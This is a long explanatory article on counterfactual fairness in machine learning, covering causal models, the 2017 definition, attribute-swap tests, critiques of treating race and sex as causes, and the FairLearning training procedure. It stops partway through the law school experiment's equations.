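# Counterfactual fairness: the causal model it needs and the problem of several sensitive attributes

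## Causal models and the definition of counterfactual fairness

A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race, sex or other sensitive attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* for the statistical models that score people in insurance, lending, hiring and policing. Those models learn from past records, which carry the effects of discrimination.

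The criterion is difficult to apply because it depends on what would have happened if a person's sensitive attribute "had been different". If a woman had been born a man, more than her recorded sex would probably differ. Her schooling might have been different, which could have changed her work history and income. Applying the criterion therefore requires an account of what the attribute changes in a person's life, and a causal model is a precise way to write that account down. Most of the problems with the criterion come from this model, and they get worse when several attributes, such as race and sex, matter together.

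### The prediction task

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Y is the outcome, here repayment. A is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that the decision should not depend on. X is the rest of the applicant's record, such as income and address. U stands for the background variables, which are unrecorded factors that help determine what is in the record and that no observed variable in the model causes. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the prediction of Y that a computer makes from the available data.

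The criterion applies to the prediction Ŷ but not to the outcome Y, because Y may itself be biased. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. A resident with no arrests may still have broken the law, and may have avoided arrest because the police patrol other streets.

People decide which characteristics belong in A before any calculation starts. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) calls this decision a value judgment that no automated procedure should make. Silva co-wrote the 2017 definition.

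### Structural equations and causal graphs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modeling to the statistics of the 1920s, and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. The version that Kusner and colleagues use, the structural causal model, has one equation for each observed variable. The equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from background variables. Their smallest example is

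X = A + U.

Let X be a score on an entrance test. Let A be 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and let U be whatever else goes into the score. Under the equation X = A + U, membership of the group adds one point. The equation works in one direction only. A change in A changes X, but an examiner who adds a point to someone's paper does not change that person's group.

A causal graph is the diagram of such a model. Each variable is a dot, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, so the test-score model is A → X ← U. The arrows never lead from a variable back to itself. A descendant of A is any variable that can be reached from A by following the arrows, in one or more steps. X is a descendant of A, but U is not, because no arrow runs into it. If the score decided who got into college, and college raised income, then admission and income would also be descendants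 of A.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations as they were. A randomized drug trial is a physical case: the experimenter's coin decides who takes the drug, and the patient's history no longer has a say. Intervening differs from observing. To observe that someone scored 5 is to learn something about that person's A and U. To write a 5 on the paper by decree teaches nothing about either. (Some critics object that nobody can intervene on a person's race at all, an objection that bears on how to draw the graph.)

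### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same person had an attribute been different. For a person with A = 1 and X = 5, an example is the score they would have received with A = 0. Computing it takes three steps, whose names come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality.

1. Abduction: reason back from the record to the background variables. Since 5 = 1 + U, this person has U = 4.
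2. Action: intervene on A, setting it to 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations forward with the new A and the old U. The score is 0 + 4 = 4.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) treats an individual at a given moment as one particular setting of the background variables U. The three steps hold that setting fixed while A changes, so the counterfactual is still about the same person.

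A predictor that uses the score, Ŷ = X, gives 5 for the actual person and 4 for the counterfactual one, so its prediction depends on the group. A predictor that uses the background variable, Ŷ = U, gives 4 for both.

In most models, the record does not determine the exact value of U. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over U, and the counterfactual score has a distribution too.

The answer of 4 also depends on an assumption implicit in X = A + U, which Silva points out is a strong one: the same U enters the score whichever group the person belongs to. Each person might instead have two background numbers, one that counts if A = 1 and another that counts if A = 0, and then we might learn little from a score of 5 in one world about the score in the other. Silva shows that two such models can agree on the result of every possible experiment, because no experiment observes the same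 person under both values of A. Kusner and colleagues accepted this from the start, and they treat the untestable parts of a model as conjectures that the modeler should hold provisionally and revise if new data contradict them.

### The definition

Kusner and colleagues define a predictor Ŷ as counterfactually fair if, for every record X = x and A = a,

P( Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a )

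for every y and for every value a′ that A can take.

P means "the probability that", and the vertical bar means "given that". The person's actual record is to the right of the bar and is the same on both sides of the equation. The evidence about this person's background therefore comes from the world in which A was a, even when the probability is for a world with A = a′.

The arrow marks an intervention. Ŷ(A←a′, U) is the prediction if A were set to a′ and every descendant of A were recomputed, with the person's background U unchanged. On the left, A←a sets the attribute to its actual value, so that side is the prediction in the actual world.

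"For every y" means that each possible prediction must keep its probability, so an unchanged average is not enough. "For every record" means that the requirement applies to each individual. Kusner and colleagues rejected the weaker alternative of comparing average predictions under the two interventions, because a model could pass that test while discriminating strongly against half the people and strongly in favor of the other half.

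They also considered a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability one. It differs from the definition only when the predictor adds its own randomness. A lender that decided by flipping a separate coin in each world would satisfy the definition, because heads is equally likely in both, but would violate the strict version, because the coins could disagree. Satisfying the definition also doesn't make a predictor accurate. Silva remarks that someone can build a counterfactually fair predictor by flipping a coin, but it will predict badly.

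Kusner and colleagues define A as the *set* of sensitive attributes. If the set holds race and sex, then a is a pair of values and a′ is any other pair, so the equation already covers a change in both at once. Their experiment on law school students included both race and sex in A. Many examples, including the ones here, simplify A to a single attribute with values 0 and 1.

### Predictors that use only non-descendants

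The definition can be used to check whether a predictor is counterfactually fair, but it doesn't provide a way to build one. Kusner and colleagues show in a lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A.

The proof follows the three steps. Let W be any set of non-descendants of A. Abduction starts from the same record on both sides of the equation, so it gives the same probabilities for U. The action step changes only the equation for A. In the prediction step, a variable can change only if a chain of arrows leads to it from A, and no such chain leads to anything in W. So W has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does anything computed from W alone. Background variables are non-descendants of A, which is why Ŷ = U passed the test above.

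This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The predictor Ŷ = X − A violates it by using the sensitive attribute and one of its descendants. Yet for the person in the example, it gives 5 − 1 = 4 in the actual world and 4 − 0 = 4 in the counterfactual one. A predictor with such inputs can still satisfy the definition if the influence of A on the prediction cancels out. Kusner and colleagues warn that it generally will not, so they recommend using non-descendants as the most straightforward approach.

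A predictor can also be designed so that the effects of A cancel. In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) compute each person's features under every value of A and feed the predictor a symmetric combination of them, such as the average, which is the same whatever order the versions are in. The person above scores 5 in one world and 4 in the other, so the average is 4.5 whichever world is the actual one. Zuo and colleagues prove that any predictor trained on such inputs, together with U, satisfies the criterion exactly if the causal model is known.

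Silva uses a similar construction to answer an objection by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who imagined a law school applicant whose disability halves their study time but who still earns good grades. They argued that a counterfactually fair predictor could treat this exceptional candidate as an average one. Silva instead builds the prediction from both the grade the applicant would get with the disability and the grade they would get without it, giving each a positive weight. Suppose two applicants have the same actual grade, but only one has the disability. The disabled applicant's grade would have been at least as high without the disability, and the other applicant's grade would have been no higher with it. The disabled applicant therefore gets a prediction at least as high as the other's, and usually higher. The reply works only if the model gets the effect of the disability right, but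 it shows that counterfactual fairness does not require treating the exceptional candidate as average.

### The red car: why leaving out the attribute can create unfairness

Deleting race from the data can fail to keep it out of a decision. Kusner and colleagues call this approach fairness through unawareness, and they use a car insurance example to show how it fails.

An insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. The insurer can observe the car, X, but not aggressiveness. Members of one racial group, A, are also more likely to prefer red cars, though they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than other people. The graph is A → X ← U → Y. An insurer that prices by car color alone charges that group more for the same risk, even though it does not use race.

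With the same numbers as in the test-score example, let X = A + U measure a driver's taste for red cars, and let Y = U be accidents. Suppose the insurer fits a straight line to past data, using only X to predict Y. The slope depends on how much of the variation in X comes from U. If the variance of U is three times that of A, the slope is 0.75. A driver with A = 1 and X = 5 would have had X = 4 in the other group, and so pays for 0.75 units of risk that come only from race.

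Adding race as a second input to the same fitting procedure gives Ŷ = X − A, which equals U. The coefficient of −1 on A removes the point that group membership had added to X, so the driver's predicted risk is 4 in both worlds. The regression is fair in this example only because it includes race. Kusner and colleagues prove the same result for any linear model with this graph, and add that every predictor built on X alone fails unless it gives everyone the same answer.

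Adding A does not always solve the problem. In the city that predicts arrests, segregated housing means that race affects where people live, and living in a neighborhood with more police raises the chance of arrest. The graph therefore also has an arrow from X to Y. If Y = U + X and X = U + A, a regression on X and A predicts 2U + A, which still depends on race. The city has to estimate U and predict from that instead. The data tables in the two cases could have the same columns, so an analyst needs the causal graph to tell which case applies.

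### Demographic parity

A predictor satisfies demographic parity if its predictions have the same distribution in every group that A defines. For a yes-or-no decision, this means the same proportion of each group gets a yes. Demographic parity compares groups rather than comparing a person with a counterfactual self, and it can be checked without a causal model.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are nearly the same, which would make the causal model unnecessary. Silva's rebuttal gives a counterexample that scores people by their standing within their own group, subtracting the group's average from X and dividing by the group's spread. If X follows a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Whether the scores are counterfactually fair depends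 on whether each person would have had the same standing in the other group. Under X = A + U everyone would, because changing groups shifts everyone's X by exactly one point. If each person had two separate background numbers instead of the single U, their standing could differ between groups, and no data would reveal it.

A predictor can also be counterfactually fair while its predictions differ between groups. This can happen when it uses variables that A does not cause but that are associated with A in the data, which the lemma allows. A predictor that uses only a U independent of A satisfies both criteria. The two criteria are therefore equivalent only in special causal models, and someone has to assume such a model before relying on the equivalence.

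### The attribute swap is a different test

Many people use the name "counterfactual fairness" for a simpler test, the attribute swap, which needs no causal graph. They change the recorded sensitive attribute, leave the other data unchanged, and check whether the output changes.

*Fairness*, a unit of Google's machine-learning course, teaches a version of counterfactual fairness. In its example, a college has 100 applicants and knows the demographic group of only six, too few to compare acceptance rates. The college can still look for two applicants from different groups who are "identical in all respects, except a given sensitive attribute" and check whether the model treats them alike. A Google glossary entry defines the term the same way and allows for "one or more" sensitive attributes.

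The two tests compare a person with A = 1 and X = 5 to different counterparts. The causal counterfactual has A = 0 and X = 4. The attribute swap produces a record with A = 0 and X = 5. Under the model, a person with that record has U = 5, which differs from the original person's U, so the record describes a different person.

| Record | Ŷ = X | Ŷ = X − A |
|---|---|---|
| Actual person (A = 1, X = 5) | 5 | 4 |
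| Causal counterfactual (A = 0, X = 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Attribute swap (A = 0, X = 5) | 5 | 5 |

Ŷ = X passes the swap but violates the 2017 definition, while Ŷ = X − A satisfies the definition but fails the swap. Any predictor that does not take A as an input passes the swap, including the insurer's model that prices by car color. On tabular data, the swap can detect a model that uses the sensitive attribute directly, but not one that relies on the attribute's effects.

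Choosing the right comparison is partly a moral question. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) discuss Clara, a researcher whose university denies her tenure because she has published only 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and was also turned down, so a comparison with all else equal shows no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that parenthood reduces women's publications more than men's. If adjusting for that difference brings her to 18 papers, she should be compared with Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not call either comparison wrong, and they note that the two coincide when the sensitive attribute has no influence on the rest of the record. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) classifies the 2017 definition as an adjusted comparison, like the one with Vincent.

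The swap is common in tests of language models, where the input is text and nobody has a causal graph for it. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define counterfactual fairness as unchanged output for inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) starts from the 2017 equation but varies only the demographic wording of a prompt. Such a test can still answer a narrower causal question. Kusner and colleagues regard experiments that randomize the names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, namely how others perceive it.

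Convenience explains much of this. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), on credit decisions, cites the difficulty of building accurate graphs and matches applicants on merit instead. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, offer some evidence on what is lost by taking the shortcut. They tried to make a neural network's predictions depend less on race by shifting its internal activity. They chose the size of the shift by trying a range of values, and estimated its direction from two sets of paired records. In one set, the records in each pair differed only in race. In the other, a small language model also changed any other details it predicted race would affect. The data covered urinary infections in young children and reoffending among defendants in Florida.

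Shifts learned from plain swaps reduced the gap between paired predictions by 0.089 to 0.154 in three of four trials, while lowering accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points. In the fourth, on the Florida data, the gap grew by 0.165. Shifts learned from the adjusted pairs reduced the gap in all four trials, though by less (0.018 to 0.088), and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Anderson and colleagues suspect that swapped records can be unrealistic, in which case the direction estimated from them partly reflects how unrealistic they are rather than race. The comparison is rough because the two sets differed in size and in filtering. The adjusted pairs were also only a language model's guesses, and the researchers discarded 32 percent of them in the infection data and 23 percent in the Florida data because they violated causal dependencies estimated from the records.

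## Drawing the causal graph

To compare a person with a counterpart of a different race or sex, an analyst has to state what else that difference would have changed. The analyst does this by drawing a causal graph in stages, deciding which attributes are sensitive, what causes them, what they affect, what the records leave out, and which effects are acceptable. Data can help with some of these decisions, but others are moral or legal. One part of the model looks like a factual matter, although no experiment could settle it.

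### Sensitive attributes and their causes

Kusner and colleagues take the list of sensitive attributes as given, but drawing the graph can reveal that the list is too short. Suppose race is on it, and a mother's race affects both her child's race and the neighborhood where the child grows up:

child's race ← mother's race → neighborhood

No arrow leads from the applicant's race to the neighborhood, so the neighborhood is a non-descendant of the applicant's race and a lender may use it. The lender's predictor would then be counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's own race while penalizing the applicant for their mother's race.

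Kusner and colleagues say this result comes from an incomplete list of sensitive attributes. They expect the list to be closed under ancestry, which means it should include every variable in the graph that causes a listed variable. Once A includes the mother's race as well as the child's, the neighborhood is a descendant of A and the lender can no longer rely on it. When a variable causes both the sensitive attribute and the prediction, other researchers call the resulting association "spurious" discrimination. Loftus and colleagues reply, much as Kusner and colleagues do, that if the prediction is unfair, that variable should count as another sensitive attribute.

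Taken literally, the rule can go too far. If religion is sensitive and birthplace influences religion, then birthplace becomes sensitive as well, along with anything in the graph that influences birthplace. Kusner and colleagues say only that analysts should "typically" expect closure, which leaves room for judgment. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Álvarez and Ruggieri avoid the question by assuming that nothing in the model causes the sensitive attribute. (The arrow from the mother's race to the child's also connects two sensitive attributes, which complicates any attempt to merge them.)

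### What the attributes affect

The analyst next asks whether changing the attribute would change each recorded variable, directly or through other variables. Leaving out an arrow is as strong a claim as drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect.

Omitting a path from the graph can decide whether a score counts as fair. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies counterfactual fairness to COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a prisoner is to reoffend after release. The news organization ProPublica had accused its maker of racial discrimination because the score's errors fell unequally on different groups. In the study's graph, no path leads from race to the score, so the effect of race is zero regardless of the data, and COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair for race. An analyst who believed that policing gives one group more prior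 charges, and that prior charges raise the score, would draw a path from race to the score through prior charges. The effect would then no longer have to be zero.

### Arrests as a biased label

The outcome Y needs the same scrutiny as the other variables. In the city that predicts crime from arrest records, Y = 1 means that a resident has a record of arrest. The graph runs A → X → Y, from race through neighborhood to arrest, and background factors U affect both X and Y. Kusner and colleagues use this graph to claim that neighborhoods with more arrests have them because of heavier policing, and that people of different races are equally likely to break the law. The arrows alone do not express this claim. Another analyst might treat arrests as an accurate record of crime and draw the same four arrows, reading X → Y as the influence of bad neighborhoods on behavior. The two analysts would have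 the same graph and data but disagree about what Y measures, so a graph needs a written account of what each variable and arrow stands for.

This disagreement affects which fairness criterion makes sense. Equality of opportunity, a common alternative, requires that people with Y = 1 receive a positive prediction at the same rate in every group. Anyone who enforces it here treats the arrest record as the truth, so cannot correct for people who broke the law where nobody was patrolling. Predicting from U instead removes the effect of race on arrests through housing.

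The example also makes some doubtful omissions. Because no arrow runs directly from A to Y, the graph implies that officers within a neighborhood treat residents of every race alike. Kusner and colleagues describe U as "the totality of socioeconomic factors and policing practices" that affect both housing and arrest. As a background variable, U cannot depend on race, but in a segregated city some socioeconomic factors, such as income, probably do. An analyst who believed this would have to draw income as a descendant of A and leave in U only the factors that race does not affect.

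### What the records leave out

Records can mislead about the graph itself if the way people entered them depended on race. Loftus and colleagues imagine police who stop people on the street to search for drugs. The records show that drug possession is more common among the people of one race whom police stopped. One explanation is that race affects drug possession, perhaps through economic status:

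race → drugs

Another is that officers respond both to race and to other signs, H, that they do not write down:

race → stopped ← H → drugs

In this second graph, race and drugs are unrelated in the whole population but become related among people whom police stopped. If officers need less reason to stop members of one group, the people they stop from other groups will tend to show more of the signs in H, which are correlated with drugs. The records contain only people whom police stopped, so an analyst cannot tell from them which graph is right and would need outside knowledge or an experiment, such as searching people at random.

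Unrecorded common causes raise a similar problem. Álvarez and Ruggieri assume that their models have none, as most work on causal fairness does, but they call the assumption "particularly deceitful" because it is hard to test and hard to do without.

### Three levels of assumption

How much an analyst must know depends on what the predictor will use. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption, each stronger than the one before. They illustrate the levels with a survey of American law students that recorded race, sex, college grades, law school entrance test scores and first-year law school grades. The task is to predict the first-year grades.

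At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded variables that are not descendants of A, and it uses all the information in them. The analyst needs no equations, only a partial causal ordering that shows which variables the sensitive attributes influence.

Often no observed variables qualify for a Level 1 predictor, which can use only variables that the sensitive attributes don't affect. Race and sex are present from birth, so they come before almost everything in an adult's record and can influence most of it. Kusner and colleagues believe that both attributes affect college grades and test scores, so a Level 1 predictor of law school grades would have no inputs and could only give every applicant the same prediction. Closure under ancestry rules out still more variables, such as the childhood neighborhood above, that the predictor could otherwise have used.

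At Level 2, the analyst postulates unobserved variables that help cause the recorded ones. For the law students, Kusner and colleagues postulate a single variable K, which they call knowledge. College grades are then

grades = b + w₁K + w₂(race) + w₃(sex) + noise,

where b and the weights w are numbers that the analyst estimates from the data. Similar equations give the test score and the first-year grades. K has the same distribution for students of every race and sex. From a student's record, the analyst infers a probability distribution for K and passes it to the predictor. The predictor thus learns about whatever the student's scores have in common once the model has accounted for race and sex, but loses anything peculiar to one of them.

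The analyst must know the subject well enough to justify the unobserved variable, not just name it. If race affects the quality of a student's schools, it probably also affects what the student knows. Knowledge in the ordinary sense would then be a descendant of race, and K could stand only for the part of it that race and sex do not affect. Silva warns that researchers very often mistake a mathematical construct for a real cause. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this risk in another example, a model of police stops in New York with an unobserved variable called "Criminality". They do not claim that the model has a solid theoretical basis.

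At Level 3, the analyst writes equations that determine each variable completely, with an error term for everything the recorded causes leave out:

grades = b + w₂(race) + w₃(sex) + e.

The error term e is the gap between a student's actual grades and the grades the equation predicts from race and sex. If the equation predicts 3.1 for students of a certain race and sex, and one of them has 3.4, e is 0.3 for that student. The test score has its own error term, and the predictor uses both error terms.

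Level 3 keeps more information than Level 2 because each error term preserves everything in a score except the part that the equation attributes to race and sex. In the law school data, the Level 3 predictor was slightly more accurate than the Level 2 one. But Level 3 requires the same strong assumption as in X = A + U, that each student keeps the same e in every counterfactual world.

### Why experiments cannot settle the equations

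Silva showed that no data can confirm that assumption. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives two complete models that predict the same results for every possible observation and experiment but imply different counterfactuals for individuals.

The setting is an imaginary drug trial in which researchers assign doses from 0 to 10 at random. Average health, m, rises with the dose up to 7 and then falls. Individual patients vary around the average, following a bell curve centered on zero. In one model, a patient's health is the average for the dose plus a personal term:

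health = m(dose) + U.

In the other, the personal term changes sign for doses above 5:

health = m(dose) + U for doses below 5, and m(dose) − U for doses above 5.

A bell curve centered on zero is symmetric, so U and −U have the same distribution. The two models therefore predict the same distribution of results at every dose, and both would fit the data from a trial of any size equally well.

Alice received a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5. The average score at that dose is 7.82, so her U is −2.82. The average at a dose of 6 is 9.75. If she had received that dose, her score would have been 6.93 under the first model and 12.57 under the second, and no experiment can determine which answer is correct.

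The same construction can change whether a predictor counts as fair. The entrance test has X = A + U, here with U distributed symmetrically around 3. In a rival model, people with A = 1 still score 1 + U, but people with A = 0 score 6 − U. Each group's scores have the same distribution as before. The person with A = 1 and X = 5 still has U = 4, but would have scored 2 in the other group, rather than 4 as in the original model. The predictor Ŷ = X − A, which was counterfactually fair under the original model, now gives this person 4 in the actual world and 2 in the counterfactual world, so it is not counterfactually fair under the rival model.

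No test score contradicts the rival model, in which whatever helps a person in one group hurts the same person in the other, but few people would find it plausible. De Lara notes that equations that simply add an error term always preserve rank, so someone at the 90th percentile of one group would have been at the 90th percentile of the other. Rank preservation may be a reasonable assumption, but analysts who add an error term because it makes the calculation easy adopt it without arguing for it. De Lara proposes that they fit the testable part of the model to data and then state separately how a person's results in different worlds are related. This makes the assumption easier to see and vary, but it remains untestable.

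Level 1 avoids this problem because it needs no equations. For the other levels, Loftus and colleagues argue that explicit equations expose assumptions to criticism. They add that a later study might measure a previously unobserved variable, which would test some of those assumptions. Analysts with several plausible models can also train a predictor to be approximately fair under all of them.

### Legitimate and illegitimate paths

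So far, every effect of a sensitive attribute has counted as unfair. A much-discussed case from the University of California at Berkeley shows why some analysts want exceptions. In the fall of 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44.3 percent of the men and 34.6 percent of the women who applied for graduate study. Individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more of the women had applied to the most selective departments. The graph is

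sex → department → admission.

Department is a descendant of sex, so the original definition generally bars a predictor from using it. Kusner and colleagues consider an analyst who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own. This analyst could say that sex is not a sensitive attribute for this decision, since sex influences admission only through department.

That solution fails if the graph also has an arrow straight from sex to admission, representing discrimination by the admissions office. For this case, Kusner and colleagues offer a path-dependent version of the criterion. Let L be the recorded variables that lie on no unfair path, and let l be their actual values for the person in question. The requirement becomes

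P( Ŷ(A←a, L←l, U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′, L←l, U) = y | X = x, A = a ).

The only change from the original is L←l, which holds the acceptable variables at their actual values on both sides. The counterpart of a woman who applied to the history department is now a man who also applied to history, whereas under the original definition he might have applied to mathematics.

The law can provide a reason to accept a causal path. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) connects causal paths with two legal doctrines: disparate treatment, which concerns direct use of the sensitive attribute, and disparate impact, which concerns practices that look neutral but harm a protected group. Under disparate impact, the law may allow a practice that is relevant to the business, an exception known as business necessity. An employer might therefore be able to defend a path from sex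 to hiring that runs through a job-related qualification, but not a direct path.

The admission figures cannot show whether applicants chose their departments freely. The researchers who first analyzed them wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded fields with poorer job prospects. Loftus and colleagues write that applicants have some control over where they apply but had none over the society and gender norms they grew up with. They consider it a judgment call whether to accept the causal path through department choice. The institution making that judgment also has an interest in the answer, because each path it declares legitimate lets it use a variable that the original definition would have ruled out.

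### The objection that race and sex are not separate causes

Some scholars think the problems start with including race or sex in the graph at all. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, criticizes detecting discrimination by measuring the effect of race on "otherwise identical units". Most earlier critics had objected that nobody can manipulate a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann argues instead that discrimination is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. On this view, a causal effect cannot establish discrimination. Establishing it requires an account of the social meanings that make up a racial category and a moral theory of how people in that category should be treated.

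In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the argument to causal graphs. These graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. In the Berkeley graph, for example, an analyst can set everyone's department to mathematics and assume that sex would still affect everything else as before.

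Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. They compare sex to Catholicism, which consists partly of practices and beliefs such as attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ. If an analyst drew these as effects of being Catholic, modularity would imply that all Catholics could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what it currently means to be a man or a woman.

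To explain why this matters morally, they also compare sex discrimination to the case of an admissions officer who turns down applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. They argue that if sex were only a bodily trait with separable effects, rejecting people for it would be no worse than rejecting them for their earlobes.

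In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) reach a similar conclusion by asking which theory of race the criterion could use. Skeptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to vary. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that an analyst can vary race in this sense apart from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose. They reject the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated. They also argue that every causal model reflects somebody's standpoint, and they ask designers to state whom they consulted about race and what they lost by turning it into a variable.

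They criticize the criterion for assuming that everything else about the person stays the same, which is true of the attribute swap but not of the 2017 definition. They also ask how anyone knows what does *not* depend on race, a harder question that does apply to the definition.

### How far the replies go

Kusner and colleagues answered an early form of the objection in 2017 by treating an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, such as changing the name on a job application to alter perceived race. Each of these may be possible, although nobody could carry out all of them together.

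This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can manipulate race. It is a weaker answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because someone must still decide which specific changes belong to race itself and which are its effects, and they dispute that boundary. The appeal to perception also covers less than the criterion does. Changing the name on an application leaves the applicant's grades as they were, while the law school model represents how race affected those grades over many years. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people do not agree on what the perception of race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that causal researchers now mostly define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and often equate that effect with disparate treatment, so it matters a great deal whether they are the same.

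Álvarez and Ruggieri accept that race and sex are social constructs, and take this as a reason for adjusted comparisons like the one between Clara and Vincent. In another example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Under their model, her male counterpart has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They say critics overlook that causal models can adjust in this way. Such comparisons answer Kohler-Hausmann's complaint about "otherwise identical" people, since the woman and her counterpart differ in salary and balance. But the model still has arrows from sex to salary and balance, so it treats sex as separate from them, and the objection about modularity remains.

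They also have the analyst claim less for the model. They say it has no ground truth and describes "an agreed view on the discrimination problem", which stakeholders and domain experts work out together and which need not be the only view or the correct one. This fits Kasirzadeh and Smart's demand that designers state their standpoint, and it is a sensible way to treat equations that nobody can test. Yet agreement does not make a counterfactual true, and the result depends on who takes part. A bank and its rejected applicants could easily disagree about whether sex affects salary through discrimination or through choice, and the idea of an agreed view gives them no way to resolve this.

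Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, respond to the modularity objection by proposing two linked models, one more detailed than the other. In their example, a bird pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because the object is red. Nobody can turn the object from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but redness is still a cause. Likewise, race can be a cause in a coarse model while names, education and social norms constitute it in a detailed one. Changing race then always means changing some of its constituents, as the critics insist.

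The framework of Mossé and colleagues shows that a causal model can include a socially constructed attribute, but it does not specify what the analyst should change. Just as the color blue covers many shades, a change of race could correspond to several different changes in its constituents. The analyst must choose among them, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is partly normative.

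The dispute may matter less than it seems for a Level 1 predictor. Such a predictor has to be independent of sex, so it should not use department choice, whether that choice is an effect of sex or part of what sex is. The objection is stronger against Levels 2 and 3, where the analyst subtracts the contribution of race or sex from a score and treats the remainder as unaffected by either. It is strongest against path-dependent fairness, which requires a sharp distinction between sex and the choices that follow from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say there is little justification for separating direct from indirect effects of sex if those choices are part of what sex means.

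## Training a predictor that meets the criterion

Once an analyst has a causal model, most of the training is ordinary machine learning. The analyst must also estimate each person's background variables, which the predictor uses in place of scores that race or sex has affected. Kusner and colleagues published a procedure for this in 2017 and tested it on data about law students. Later researchers have mostly tried to recover the accuracy the procedure loses or to reduce the causal knowledge it requires.

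### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues call the procedure FairLearning. It starts from a causal model and a set of past records that include the outcome Y.

1. For each person in the records, draw several values of the background variables U from the distribution that the model implies for someone with that X and A. This is the abduction step. If no formula gives the distribution, the computer can approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of drawing random samples.
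2. Replace each person's record with several copies, one for each draw of U, all with the person's actual outcome.
3. Train a predictor on the enlarged dataset. It can be a regression or a neural network, but its only inputs are U and any recorded variables that are not descendants of A.
4. For a new person, draw values of U from their X and A, run the predictor on each draw, and report the average.

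If a new applicant's record fits two values of U equally well, and the predictor gives a 30 percent chance of repayment for one and 90 percent for the other, the reported chance is 60 percent.

Race, sex and their descendants affect the prediction only through the estimate of U, so an institution that uses FairLearning has to know each applicant's race and sex. It can use past outcomes to fit the causal model, but not to estimate an individual's U, because a new applicant has no outcome yet.

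Step 3 does not penalize unfair predictions, so the guarantee depends entirely on the causal model used in step 1. Some other methods, such as the variational fair autoencoder, penalize differences between the estimates of U for people with the same X but from different groups. Kusner and colleagues argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. In the entrance-test model, X = A + U, so if two people both scored 5, the estimate of U should be 4 for the one with A = 1 and 5 for the one with A = 0. Making those estimates more alike would bring back the effect of A that abduction had removed.

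### The law school experiment

The law school data come from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 schools. In the equations below, GPA is a student's college grade-point average, LSAT is the entrance test score, and FYA is the average grade in the first year of law school. Kusner and colleagues treated race and sex as sensitive attributes, trained their predictors of FYA on 80 percent of the students and tested them on the rest.

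Their Level 2 predictor, Fair K, uses the unobserved variable K, or knowledge. With R for race and S for sex, the model is

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))

FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1).

Normal(m, s) is a bell curve with mean m and spread s. The Poisson distribution gives whole numbers, and the exponential keeps its mean positive. The lowercase letters are weights estimated from the data. Kusner and colleagues inferred K for each student with Stan, a program for fitting such models, and predicted FYA from K alone.

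The Level 3 predictor, Fair Add, has no K. Its equations are

GPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + e₁
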